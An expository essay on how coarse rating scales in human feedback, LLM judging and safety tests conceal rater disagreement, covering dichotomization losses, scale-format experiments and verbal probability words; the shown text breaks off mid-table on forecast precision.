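# How coarse rating labels hide disagreement in AI feedback and evaluation

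## What a coarse label keeps and what it drops

A coarse label is a rating that someone picks from a few ordered options, such as pass or fail, a number from 1 to 5, or "low", "medium" and "high". Both people and AI systems rate AI outputs this way, and the labels matter especially in human feedback, LLM judging and safety tests. In human feedback, people rate or compare a model's responses, and developers use the results to train a reward model, a second model that learns to score responses. Developers then use its scores to train the first model. LLM judges are large language models (the systems behind chatbots) that rate outputs in place of people. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, calls them a standard tool for evaluating generative systems at scale. In safety tests, people or LLM judges mark responses as safe or unsafe, or grade how harmful they are, to find out how a model behaves when users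 ask for something dangerous.

Many of these ratings use a Likert scale, a short ordered scale of usually three to seven points. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) points out that a Likert scale is strictly a collection of questions rated this way, but AI researchers commonly use the name for a single question.

Projects often collect several ratings per item but keep only one pooled label, usually the majority vote, median or mean. In *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (2026), three LLM annotators labelled 32,000 items for a safety test. When they disagreed strongly, such as by two or more points on a safety score from 0 to 4, a further AI-assisted step chose the label. This happened for 6,438 items, about a fifth of the total. A majority vote or the median settled smaller disagreements.

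Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality, interviewed ten people who had worked on annotation teams, and concluded that the field commonly treats agreement as quality. They object that annotators can agree because they all misread the concept in the same way. When labels are coarse, two raters can also pick the same option while holding quite different opinions, because the scale offers nothing in between. This is false consensus, agreement in labels among raters whose underlying judgments differ materially. (Social psychologists use the phrase for people's habit of overestimating how many others share their views.) Anyone who relies on such ratings therefore has to work out when matching labels are evidence of shared judgment, which can't be done by counting the matches.

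### How a judgment becomes a label

Statisticians have a simple model of this step. Suppose a rater forms a finer opinion before looking at the options: this response is fairly harmful, say 55 on a scale where 0 is harmless and 100 is as bad as it gets. Call that underlying judgment *x*. The rater also has cut-offs, the points at which they move from one label to the next. The label is just the name of the interval in which *x* falls:

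label = *k* if *c*(*k*−1) < *x* ≤ *c*(*k*)

Here *c*(*k*) is the upper cut-off of label *k*. A scale with five labels has four cut-offs, because the lowest label has no lower limit and the highest has no upper limit. With cut-offs at 20, 40, 60 and 80, the rater above reports a 3, and so does anyone with the same cut-offs whose judgment is 41 or 60. *A Brief Introduction on Latent Variable Based Ordinal Regression Models* (Wieditz, Miller and colleagues, 2024) explains the formula to medical researchers who analyse surveys. *Bayesian Nonparametric Models for Multiple Raters* (Mignemi and Manolopoulou, 2024) uses it in a model of many raters grading many people.

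Coarse labels keep the order of a rater's judgements. If a rater with steady cut-offs gives one response a 4 and another a 3, that rater judged the first one higher, but the labels don't show how much higher. Wieditz and colleagues note that the step from "unsure" to "rather consent" might be large, and the step from there to "absolutely consent" only small. Analysts nevertheless code the answers 1 to 5 and calculate with them. *Logistic Multidimensional Data Analysis for Ordinal Response Variables* describes this as standard practice and repeats Liddell and Kruschke's warning that it can distort effect sizes and even invert the differences between groups.

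The model is an idealisation, since raters don't carry exact numbers in their heads. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, add random error to the judgment, so an item close to a cut-off may get one label today and the adjacent label tomorrow. Using a single *x* also assumes that all raters are answering the same question. If one rater considers both how likely a response is to hurt someone and how badly, and another considers only how badly, no set of cut-offs along one line describes them both.

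### Errors in both directions

If the same harm scale has only one cut-off, at 50, every score above it is labelled "unsafe" and the rest are labelled "safe". Two raters who score a response at 55 and 95 both report "unsafe", so the labels hide a 40-point gap. If they score another response at 48 and 52, one reports "safe" and the other "unsafe", so a 4-point gap looks like complete disagreement. Someone who only counted matching labels would conclude that the raters agree more on the first response, even though their scores for it are ten times as far apart.

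More labels shrink both errors without removing them. With a cut-off every 20 points, the raters at 55 and 95 report a 3 and a 5, so their disagreement is visible. But judgments of 41 and 59 still both become a 3, while 59 and 61 become a 3 and a 4. A longer scale also helps only if raters use the extra labels. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, argue that safe/unsafe ratings are too coarse for aligning models with what people want, but they warn that a Likert scale doesn't guarantee meaningful severity ratings either. Some raters may use only the two ends, which turns a five-point scale into pass/fail, and others may give nearly everything the same few scores.

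Ethayarajh and Jurafsky proved that rounding errors need not cancel out in an average over many items, even when a rater values each text somewhere from 0 to 5, sees the points as evenly spaced and consistently rounds up to the next whole number. As an invented example, suppose every text from system A is worth 3.0 to this rater, while half of system B's texts are worth 2.1 and the other half 3.1. System A is better on average, 3.0 against 2.6, but after rounding up, B scores higher, 3.5 against 3. Collecting more ratings doesn't help, because the rounding causes the error. The reversal can happen only when the true averages are less than one point apart, but Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that this is common because new systems are often small improvements on the best existing ones.

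### Raters put their cut-offs in different places

So far both raters have had the same cut-offs. In practice people's cut-offs differ too, and survey researchers have worried about this for decades. King and colleagues illustrate the problem with a survey that asks people whether they are elderly, middle-aged, a young adult or a child. In a country with low life expectancy, people might call themselves elderly from 40, while people in the United States would start much later. Two people of the same age can then give different answers, though neither is mistaken about their age.

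In 2002, King and colleagues asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Mexican respondents reported less say than the Chinese respondents, although Mexican voters had recently removed their ruling party in a free election. The respondents also rated short descriptions of invented people on the same scale, which showed how each respondent used the options. When King and colleagues corrected for these differences, the ranking of the two countries reversed. Of the Chinese respondents, 40% had rated their own say below that of an invented man who cannot vote and "suffers in silence". The correction assumes that everyone understands the descriptions in the same way and applies the same cut-offs to themselves as to the people described.

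LLM raters have cut-offs of their own. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine language models rate social media comments for hatefulness and placed the models on a scale derived from the ratings of 11,143 people. All nine flagged comments more readily than the median human. Yet a second scale, built from the models' ratings alone, put the comments in nearly the same order as the human one (a rank correlation of 0.916, where 1 would mean identical order). So the models and the people largely agreed about which comments were worse, and a good part of the difference was in how hateful a comment had to be before they flagged it. The difference varied by question, though. On dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the models were generally more reluctant to give high ratings than their overall readiness to flag would predict.

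Ahn notes that the same rating from two LLM judges can stand for different quality. A model scored by a lenient judge can also outrank one scored by a strict judge, and *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives this as a reason to estimate each judge's severity before ranking. Different cut-offs can also produce the same label from raters whose judgments differ. A rater who judges the harm at 35 and has a cut-off of 30 reports "unsafe", and so does a rater who judges it at 85 and has a cut-off of 80.

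Researchers disagree about whether to assume that raters share a scale. Sachdeva and Boudol place all raters on a common scale and interpret the remaining differences as strictness or misfit. Mishra and colleagues do not assume a common scale, because people from different groups may perceive severity itself differently, and a single-scale model would treat that difference as error. Their caution seems right for questions such as offensiveness, where there is little reason to expect everyone to share one ordering, but it makes scores from different people harder to compare.

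### Four reasons for two different labels

When one rater marks a response "safe" and another marks it "unsafe", at least four different things may have happened. The numbers below are invented and use the same harm scale.

| Cause | What may have happened |
|---|---|
| Different judgments | Both have a cut-off at 50. One judges the harm at 30, the other at 70. |
| Different cut-offs | Both judge the harm at 45. One has a cut-off at 60, the other at 40. |
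| Ambiguous item or instruction | Nobody said whether to rate the user's request or the model's reply. One rated a dangerous request, the other a polite refusal. |
| Careless error | Both judge the harm at 70 and have a cut-off at 50. One clicked the wrong button. |

The boundaries between these causes can shift. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) observe that many safety datasets contain both a request and a reply but only one safe/unsafe label, and that annotators may mix the two up even when told to rate only the reply. When the instructions are clear, the cause in the third row of the table becomes annotator error. The paper lists three causes of its own: operational failures, where annotators misunderstand the task or do it badly; ambiguous policy wording; and value pluralism, where people hold different views of what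 counts as harm. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the last two overlap, since clarifying a vague rule requires a value judgment.

Harvey and colleagues count five causes of disagreement. They separate unclear instructions from items that contain too little information to decide, and they add the identity of the annotator, as when an AI system fills in a survey meant to capture human preferences. How often each cause occurs presumably depends on the task. According to *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of work on annotator disagreement, Sandri and colleagues found that subjectivity was the most common cause in the labelling of offensive language. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes only between noise that a project should fix and signal that it should keep.

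Neither Oesterling and colleagues nor Harvey and colleagues list differing cut-offs as a separate cause of disagreement. The omission is defensible, because where a person draws the line for "unsafe" may well express their values. But two people who see the same harm and differ only in strictness need to discuss different things than two people who see different harms. Some differences in labelling also have little to do with values. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) describes an annotator who assigned a core emotion to only 184 of 1,677 items, so comparisons with two colleagues mostly measured how sparingly this person used labels. Those comparisons are weak evidence that the annotator read the texts differently, and the researchers couldn't separate the annotator's habits from the selection of items with the data they had.

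With one label per item from each rater, an analyst usually can't tell whether raters differ in their judgments or in their cut-offs, partly because different combinations of the two produce the same label. A judgment of 60 with a cut-off at 50 gives "unsafe", and so does a judgment of 40 with a cut-off at 30. Wieditz and colleagues state the general rule that adding the same constant to every judgment and every cut-off leaves the distribution of answers unchanged. Collecting more items doesn't solve the problem by itself. Suppose one rater has the same cut-offs as a colleague but finds every item ten points worse, while another shares the colleague's judgments but has cut-offs ten points lower. These two raters will give identical labels however many items they rate. To tell them apart, the analyst needs information besides those labels, such as that provided by the invented people in the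 survey by King and colleagues.

On a longer scale, the size of a miss can hint at its cause. In *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) attribute labels one step away from the reference answer to fuzzy boundaries between categories, while labels two or more steps away often point to a deeper misunderstanding. A pass/fail scale removes this hint because every miss is one step. Raters can also report one of the causes directly if the form lets them. In GoEmotions, a dataset of comments with emotion labels, annotators could mark a text as very unclear, and did so in 3,411 of 211,225 ratings.

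Majority voting discards more information, because two votes for "unsafe" and one for "safe" become "unsafe", just as three votes for "unsafe" would. Oesterling and colleagues object that this treats all causes of disagreement alike, although a misunderstanding calls for better training, a vague policy for better wording, and a real difference in values for deliberation about whose view should count. Misjudging the cause can also cost annotators money. Harvey and colleagues cite a study by Zhang and colleagues in which managers often treated low agreement as annotator error and rejected the work of large numbers of annotators without paying them, when ambiguous or impossible tasks were more likely explanations.

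## Choosing between pass/fail, few-point and numeric scales

The rating form limits what anyone can later learn about a disagreement, so a project has to choose its scale before collecting any ratings. Four formats are common.

| Format | What the rater does | What the rating records |
|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | Picks one of two labels | On which side of a single cut-off the item falls |
| Few-point scale | Picks one of about three to seven ordered labels | In which of a few intervals the item falls |
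| Slider or 0 to 100 | Marks a position or enters a number | A position, in units that each rater may use differently |
| Best-worst ranking | Picks the best and the worst of a small set, usually four | The order of the items, but not how good any of them is |

With best-worst ranking, once a rater has picked the best and worst of four responses, an analyst knows the order of five of the six possible pairs. But the ranking doesn't show whether even the best response was acceptable, which is a serious gap in safety work, where all four may be dangerous. Best-worst ranking also takes about 4.5 times as long as sorting items into categories, according to an estimate cited in *Baby Bear* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of rating formats.

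The starting position of the handle on a numeric slider may bias the rater's answer. A visual analogue scale avoids this by giving the rater a blank line to click on. Some researchers give numeric ratings a unit, such as the amount of money a rater would pay for the better response.

### What it costs to split a scale in two

Psychologists worked out long ago what a study loses when it cuts a finer score into "high" and "low". Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, considered a score and an outcome that are both normally distributed (they follow the bell curve) and have a correlation of *r*. The score might be a harm rating, and the outcome something the rating ought to predict, such as an expert's assessment. After the cut, the correlation becomes

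*r*(split) = *r* × *h* / √(*p*(1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the share of items above the cut and *h* is the height of the standard bell curve at that point. The fraction is the correlation between the new two-way label and the score it came from. For a cut at the median, *p* is 0.5 and *h* is 0.399, so the fraction is about 0.80 and a correlation of 0.50 shrinks to 0.40. The share of the outcome's variation that the score explains is the square of the correlation, so it falls to 0.64 of its former size. About 36% of the explained variance is gone. (The abstract of Cohen's paper gives the remaining share as 0.647, a slip for the 0.637 in the text.)

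A pass/fail cutoff loses more information when it splits the items unevenly. A cutoff one standard deviation from the mean removes 56% of the explained variance. At one and a half standard deviations, where only about 7% of items land in the smaller group, the loss is 73%. This matters for safety tests because "unsafe" responses are often rare.

Researchers can make up for the information lost to coarse labels by collecting more data. By Cohen's calculation, a study with an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30 needs 84 cases with the full scores, but 133 if the scores are split at the median into two labels. Using more labels reduces the loss without requiring more cases. If equal numbers of items fall under each label and the analyst codes the labels 1, 2, 3 and so on, the loss by the same calculation is 21% for three labels, 11% for five and 8% for seven.

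Evaluators often check an LLM judge by correlating its pass/fail labels with a person's, which means that both variables are split. MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues (2002), in *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*, give the formula for two median splits:

*r*(both split) = 2 × arcsin(*r*) / π

If the underlying judgments of the person and the LLM judge correlate at 0.90, their pass/fail labels correlate at only 0.71. An underlying correlation of 0.80 becomes 0.59. Cohen applied the single-split factor twice, which is nearly right for weak correlations but would turn 0.90 into 0.57 instead of 0.71.

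In small samples, splitting scores into two categories has an erratic effect on correlations. MacCallum and colleagues drew 50 simulated cases from a population with a correlation of 0.40. The sample correlation was 0.30 and statistically significant. It fell to 0.21 and was no longer significant after they split one variable, and it fell to 0.06 after they split both. They also ran 10,000 simulations with 50 cases each and a true correlation of 0.30. In 2,430 of these, the split raised the sample correlation by chance. So if pass/fail labels predict an outcome better than the full scores in a small pilot, that is weak evidence for using pass/fail.

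Splitting scores into high and low can even create false effects. In another example from MacCallum and colleagues, two correlated variables seemed to predict an outcome, but one of them had a weight of zero with the full scores. When they split both variables at the median, that one became a significant predictor. An evaluator who splits helpfulness and politeness ratings this way could wrongly conclude that users care about politeness when they only care about helpfulness.

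All these figures assume normal distributions. Cohen thought the factors might be 1% to 15% higher in real data, which would still leave a substantial loss. The figures also describe an analyst who groups scores into categories after raters have given them. They apply to a pass/fail *question* only if raters answer it by comparing a finer judgment with a cut-off, which can't be confirmed from the algebra.

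### What happens when people use different formats

Experiments with raters broadly support the arithmetic. In *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales* (2000), Preston and Colman had 149 people rate a recently visited shop or restaurant on scales with two to eleven options and on a 101-point scale. Scales with two, three or four options did relatively poorly on several measures of reliability, validity and discriminating power, and results improved up to about seven options. Internal consistency, however, did not differ significantly between the scales.

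Lozano, García-Cueto and Muñiz (2008), in *Effect of the Number of Response Categories*, view the four-point scale more favorably, accepting it as the minimum, but they also found little gain beyond seven options. They warn that extra options may add error when people can't tell them apart. The gains also shrink in the calculation above, where going from two labels to five recovers 25 of the 36 lost percentage points and going from five to seven recovers only about three more.

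Han and colleagues studied a task closer to AI feedback than rating a restaurant one has visited. They asked crowdworkers to rate how positive or negative the text of 100 Amazon reviews was, and collected ten ratings per review in each format. They measured consistency with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between items rather than from the raters. They also compared the average ratings with the stars the reviewers had given.

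| Format | ICC of a single rating | Rank correlation with the stars |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-point scale | 0.74 | 0.881 |
| Slider | 0.74 | 0.881 |
| Visual analogue scale | 0.64 | 0.877 |

The seven-point scale and the slider tied on both measures, and workers were fastest with the slider, which Han and colleagues recommend. The tie may partly reflect the use of star ratings as the reference. Stars have only five levels, so a format that picks up differences between two four-star reviews scores little better for it. Averaging also helps the seven-point scale, because the mean of ten ratings is a fairly fine-grained score. When Han and colleagues took just one rating per review and compared it with a 27-level ranking built from repeated best-worst choices, the slider matched the ranking noticeably better. The case for a slider is therefore stronger when a project can collect only one or two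 ratings per item than when it averages ten.

Han and colleagues also tried separate questions for positive and negative feelings, but the ICC of the ordinal version fell from 0.74 to 0.60 and workers took longer. Agreement was also low when workers used the slider for a hard task, rating chatbot replies, where the correlation between annotators was only about 0.3.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky compared stories written by people and by four sizes of GPT-3, an older language model. They expected raters to show five preferences, such as favouring each model over the next smaller one. Average ratings on a five-point scale showed two of the five. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky then had raters read stories from two systems and say how likely they were to prefer one system over the other, and these answers showed all five. But raters were now judging whole systems instead of single stories, so the experiment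 can't show how much of the earlier failure was due to the five-point scale.

### People and LLM judges on three numeric ranges

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six LLM judges each score the same 150 items on three scales, 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The items came from six benchmarks (standard test sets), 25 from each, covering sentence similarity, toxicity, moral choices, truthfulness, summaries and chatbot answers. The students' sessions were about a week or more apart. The table gives the ICC of each panel's average score, then the ICC between the average student and the average model.

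| Scale | Students | Models | Students and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.957 | 0.944 | 0.853 |
| 0–10 | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.805 |
| 0–100 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.840 |

The models matched the students most closely on the 0–5 scale, but this is weak evidence for coarse labels. Li and colleagues let raters use fractions on every scale, so someone could enter 3.7 on the short scale as easily as 74 on the long one. The scales therefore differed much more in range than in number of options. And if having fewer options were the reason for the closer match, the 0–10 scale should have come second, but it came last.

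The 0–5 scale's lead over 0–100 is also slim, at 0.013. It did best on four of the six benchmarks, but 0–100 did better for sentence similarity (0.928 against 0.905), and 0–10 did better for chatbot answers from the MT-Bench benchmark (0.570 against 0.517). Of the six models, three matched the students best on 0–5, one tied, and two did better on 0–100.

Much of the weak result for the 0–10 scale comes from the six male students. Their agreement with the models dropped from 0.839 on the 0–5 scale to 0.751 on the 0–10 scale, while the women's dropped only from 0.831 to 0.805. With six people in each group, one or two unusual raters could cause a drop like the men's, so this evidence is too weak to justify avoiding 0–10 scales.

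There is stronger evidence that a judge's scores change when the range does. Li and colleagues converted each model's scores to a common range and checked whether they agreed across the three scales. Agreement was very high on moral choices, with an average intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.958. On MT-Bench the average was 0.740, and the smallest model, Mistral 7B, scored only 0.479. If an evaluator scores one chatbot from 0 to 5 and another from 0 to 100, multiplying the first chatbot's scores by 20 therefore doesn't make the results comparable.

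The pooled figures also make the models look more reliable than they are on some tasks. On the 0–5 scale, the panel of models had an ICC of 0.944 over all items, but 0.632 on MT-Bench and 0.573 on summaries. The students reached 0.899 and 0.930 on those two tasks. Li and colleagues explain that the easy benchmarks dominate the total. A team choosing a scale should look at results for its own kind of task.

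### When coarse labels are the better choice

MacCallum and colleagues write that a defender of splitting would have to argue either that the discarded detail is only error or that discarding it brings a benefit that makes up for the loss. Both arguments have some merit in AI evaluation.

Fine scales record noise. A rater who enters 63 today may enter 70 tomorrow, and some people use only multiples of ten, so two-digit scores look far more precise than they are. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that on the same 0–100 scale one person may score everything between 0 and 10 and another everything between 90 and 100. Converting these scores to pass/fail with a cut at 50 would turn that difference in number habits into total disagreement, because the first rater would fail every response and the second would pass every one. Cohen argued that even when a variable is crude, splitting it leaves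 the original measurement error in place and adds rounding error. Noise is therefore a good reason to prefer seven options to 101 but a poor reason to prefer two. The slider in *Baby Bear* was also no less consistent than the seven-point scale.

The case for coarse labels is stronger when the designer can define each one. Nobody can write a definition for each of 101 numbers, but a rule such as "fail if the response names a dose" is clear, and raters who follow it may disagree less than they would on any graded scale. The experiments above compared formats, not definitions, so they don't show how large this benefit is.

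Some properties are also yes-or-no by nature. A program either passes its tests or doesn't, so a numeric scale would add nothing. It is harder to tell whether a looser quality, such as reasonableness, is yes-or-no too. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) had models continue conversations written by professional scriptwriters, and five people rated each continuation. The raters used a five-point scale for how similar the content was to the writer's own next line. They used three levels for style, because pilot participants had found a five-point style scale confusing, and answered yes or no on whether the continuation was reasonable. Subasic and colleagues had tried other formats in the pilot, including comparisons, but annotators struggled to rank one reasonable reply above another. They concluded that people mostly see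 reasonableness as absolute, and that forcing a comparison adds noise and lowers agreement.

Using a pilot this way was sensible, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the one drawn from it. Annotators had trouble ranking two acceptable replies. That is evidence against forced comparisons, since a rater may find several replies equally reasonable, but it is weaker evidence against a graded scale. The instructions also told annotators to answer "no" if a reply was excessively wordy or excessively rude. Wordiness and rudeness come in degrees, so at least some annotators were probably applying their own cut-offs.

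The yes/no item worked as a filter, because random replies scored low and every real model scored well above 80% of the maximum. But with all the real models scoring so high, it barely separated one from another, and Subasic and colleagues treat it mainly as a sanity check. They also had LLM judges rate, in both yes/no and 1–5 formats, whether a model's reply carried the same content as the writer's. The yes/no judge correlated better with people than the 1–5 judge on their own data (0.40 against 0.26), but worse on conversations from LLM Arena, a collection of chatbot comparisons (0.32 against 0.41). They used different coefficients for binary, categorical and numeric scores, so we can't tell from these numbers which format is better.

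The most practical argument for pass/fail labels is that many decisions are binary. A developer releases a model or holds it back, and a filter blocks a response or lets it through. These decisions need a cut-off, but each rater doesn't have to apply their own before reporting a judgment. If raters give scores, the team can set one cut-off and lower it when it adapts the product for children. With pass/fail labels, it would have to collect the ratings again. Cohen noticed that psychiatric researchers similarly split symptom scales near the top so that only clear-cut cases would count. Plots of the full data almost always showed a straight-line relation, with no natural break where the researchers had split the scale.

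I expect the binary answer to be clearly better in one situation, when the rater's decision is itself the outcome. If a moderator's job is to remove posts, the answer to "would you remove this?" is exactly what the team wants to know, and a harm score would only help predict it.

Streiner (2002), in *Breaking up is Hard to Do*, allows splitting scores into groups on two statistical grounds, a highly skewed variable or a nonlinear relation between two variables. Harm scores may well be highly skewed, since most responses in a test can score at or near zero. MacCallum and colleagues would still keep the scores and transform them, or fit a curve. Keeping the scores seems wiser, because a team can still present a split if that is the clearest summary.

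### Collecting finer scores and collapsing them later

For most graded qualities, a team should therefore collect more detail than it intends to report. Seven labels are enough when several people rate each item, but a slider may be better when only one or two do. An LLM judge can return decimals, as long as the team keeps the same range throughout. Best-worst ranking suits small sets where only the order matters. Pass/fail is enough on its own for a true yes-or-no property, and for other properties the team can ask for it alongside a score.

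Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend marking the ends of the scale with examples of the best and worst possible outputs, so that every rater's scale covers the same range of quality. They add that this works for tasks such as translation, where good outputs resemble each other, but not for open-ended tasks such as writing stories.

Anchors may also pull ratings towards their own value. Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020), in *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, had 77 crowdworkers rate chatbot replies for readability and coherence with any numbers they liked. Some of them saw a standard reply with a fixed score of 100. Among workers who rated both qualities on one screen, this anchor raised the average rating from 58.92 to 72.94 and the ICC for readability from 0.74 to 0.921. The workers may have understood the task better, or the number 100 may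 have pulled their ratings in the same direction. Santhanam and colleagues suspect the second explanation, though they couldn't separate the effect of the number from that of the text. When workers rated one quality per screen, the anchor raised consistency for coherence but slightly lowered it for readability. A team can check for this pull by leaving the anchors out for part of the pilot group. If the anchored raters agree more and their average is also closer to the anchor, the pull may explain some of the extra agreement.

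The pilot should include repeat ratings, far enough apart that raters forget their first answers. Suppose a rater scores 40 responses from 0 to 100, scores them again a week later, and the differences between the two rounds have a standard deviation of 14. Dividing by √2 gives an error of about 10 points for a single rating. This rater can't reliably tell a 60 from a 65, so bands of 20 points would lose little real information, but a single cut at 50 would hide the difference between a 55 and a 95. The pilot also shows which parts of the scale raters use. If nearly everyone chooses 0, 50 or 100, the slider records little more than a three-point scale would.

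The team should collapse the scores into pass/fail only after that. It should fix the cut-off before seeing which model does better, keep the original scores, and repeat the comparison with the cut-off a little higher and a little lower. If model A beats model B at 50 but loses at 45 and 55, the team can't rank the two models by their pass rates.

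## How people and models read verbal grades

Many scales label their options with words instead of numbers. A rater picks "likely" or "unlikely", or "minor" or "serious", and whoever uses the result has to convert the word to an amount without knowing the rater's cut-offs. Most of the research is about probability words, because it is easy to ask people what percentage a word stands for.

### "A serious possibility"

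In March 1951, US intelligence agencies concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent, a member of the board that had overseen the estimate, what odds they had meant. Kent said he had been thinking of 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent (1964) recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he then asked the other board members. The lowest answer was 20 to 80 and the highest 80 to 20. They had worked on the text together and approved the sentence, but their agreement on the phrase hid their disagreement about the odds.

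Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to solve the problem with definitions. They began with eleven phrases and attached odds to each, but decided that the evidence couldn't support such fine distinctions and that readers wouldn't notice them. They then started from the odds instead and settled on five levels.

| Phrase | Chance | Give or take |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | about 6 points |
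| Probable | 75% | about 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | about 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | about 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | about 5 points |

Kent reserved "possible", without any adjective, for events whose odds nobody could estimate. Some colleagues objected that his definitions gave language a false precision, and he eventually gave up on an agreed vocabulary. Other offices also had strict definitions, but theirs differed from his. Interpreters of aerial photographs used "possible" for roughly what Kent called "probable", and "probable" for what he called "almost certain". Kent also noticed that a correct label can mislead. His table calls an event with a 30% chance "improbable", but if the event is important, that word sounds more dismissive than the writer intends. Anyone who writes verbal risk levels for AI systems has the same problem.

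### How far readers differ

Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a companion to Kent's article, surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. They assigned each of 41 expressions a probability from 0 to 100 percent, in steps of ten. The table shows the analysts' most common answer and the share of each group that answered within ten points of its own most common answer.

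| Expression | Analysts' most common answer | Analysts within 10 points | Policy officers within 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90 | 99% | 94% |
| Probably | 75 | 90% | 86% |
| Unlikely | 20 | 80% | 79% |
| Possibly | 50 | 53% | 51% |
| Serious possibility | 60 | 49% | 55% |

Wark counted an expression as having a consensus if 70% of the answers fell within ten points of the same value, and 16 of the 41 expressions met that standard. This is lenient, since someone who reads "likely" as 60% and someone who reads it as 80% both count as agreeing. For "serious possibility", the answers ranged from about 25% to 95%. The policy officers tended to give lower numbers than the analysts whose reports they read. Their most common answer for "highly likely" was 80%, compared with 90% for the analysts.

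Words for amounts worked less well. About a third of respondents said that "substantial", "significant" and "limited" portions had no numerical meaning. Among the rest, the most common range for both "substantial" and "significant" was 20% to 50%. A harm scale that uses both words would therefore need definitions to distinguish the two levels.

*Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, a text on intelligence analysis, describes an experiment with 23 NATO officers who regularly read intelligence reports. They read sentences that were identical except for the probability phrase and gave a percentage for each. The officers broadly agreed about "better than even" but differed widely on other phrases. Their answers didn't follow Kent's ranges, although they were familiar with them.

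The same text describes an analyst who wrote that a ceasefire "could be broken within a week" and meant a chance of about 30%. A colleague who had helped with the article thought the chance was about 80%, but both had believed they agreed. People can also believe they disagree when their estimates are close. Two officers argued for months about whether a source was "probably" genuine or "probably" under hostile control. They stopped arguing when they finally gave numbers and each gave their own view "at least" a 51% chance of being right.

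### Stable averages and scattered individuals

Other researchers have found a lot of agreement about similar words. *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) compiles average readings of 52 expressions from 20 studies. For most expressions the averages varied only modestly, even though the studies used different questions and instructions and their participants included students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. Mosteller and Youtz therefore suggested that the averages might be useful for standard definitions. *How Medical Professionals Evaluate Expressions of Probability* (Kong, Barnett and Mosteller) likewise reports nearly identical medians for physicians, medical students and other professionals.

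The exception in the synthesis was "possible", which meant distinctly different things to different people. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) describes two clusters of answers, one near zero and one near fifty. The paper uses a human average of about 37 for the word, which may be far from what most readers have in mind.

These findings are compatible with Kent's, because an average can be stable across studies while individuals differ a lot. Suppose people's readings of "likely" have a standard deviation of 15 points. If two researchers each survey 100 people, the difference between their averages has a standard deviation of about 2 points (15 × √(2/100)), while the difference between two individual readers has a standard deviation of about 21 points (15 × √2). A standard translation of "likely" is therefore useful for interpreting the answers of a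 large panel, but much less useful when one or two people rate each item.

Word scales can also be lopsided. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz found in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions* that positive words such as "likely" are usually closer to 50% than their negative counterparts. In the human averages that Petridis and colleagues use, "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85 instead of 100, as they would if they were equally far from 50. An analyst who codes the two words as equally far from the midpoint therefore introduces an error, even if every rater gives them their average meanings.

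Publishing a list of definitions may not help much, because people often ignore them (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019, *Verbal probabilities*). *Biases in Estimating Probabilities* recommends putting the number in brackets directly after the word. A rating form can do the same, with options such as "unlikely (10–30%)".

### Do the numbers carry information?

People often object that percentages suggest more precision than anyone has. One intelligence scholar asked what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance, beyond greater conviction. If the objection is right, replacing both numbers with one broad category should not make forecasts less accurate, and might even improve them by pulling overconfident ones back from the extremes.

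Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested this with 888,328 forecasts from a tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. The forecasters were 1,832 volunteers, who gave percentages for 380 questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The researchers scored each forecast with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is

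(*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 60% forecast scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't.

They then rounded every forecast to the midpoint of its category and scored it again. With three categories (low, medium and high confidence), every forecast between 67% and 100% became 83.3%. Two categories correspond to phrases such as "we believe", which mean only that the writer thinks something is more likely than not. The table shows how much worse the Brier scores became on average.

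| Forecasters | Official seven-phrase scale | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.7% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.8% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

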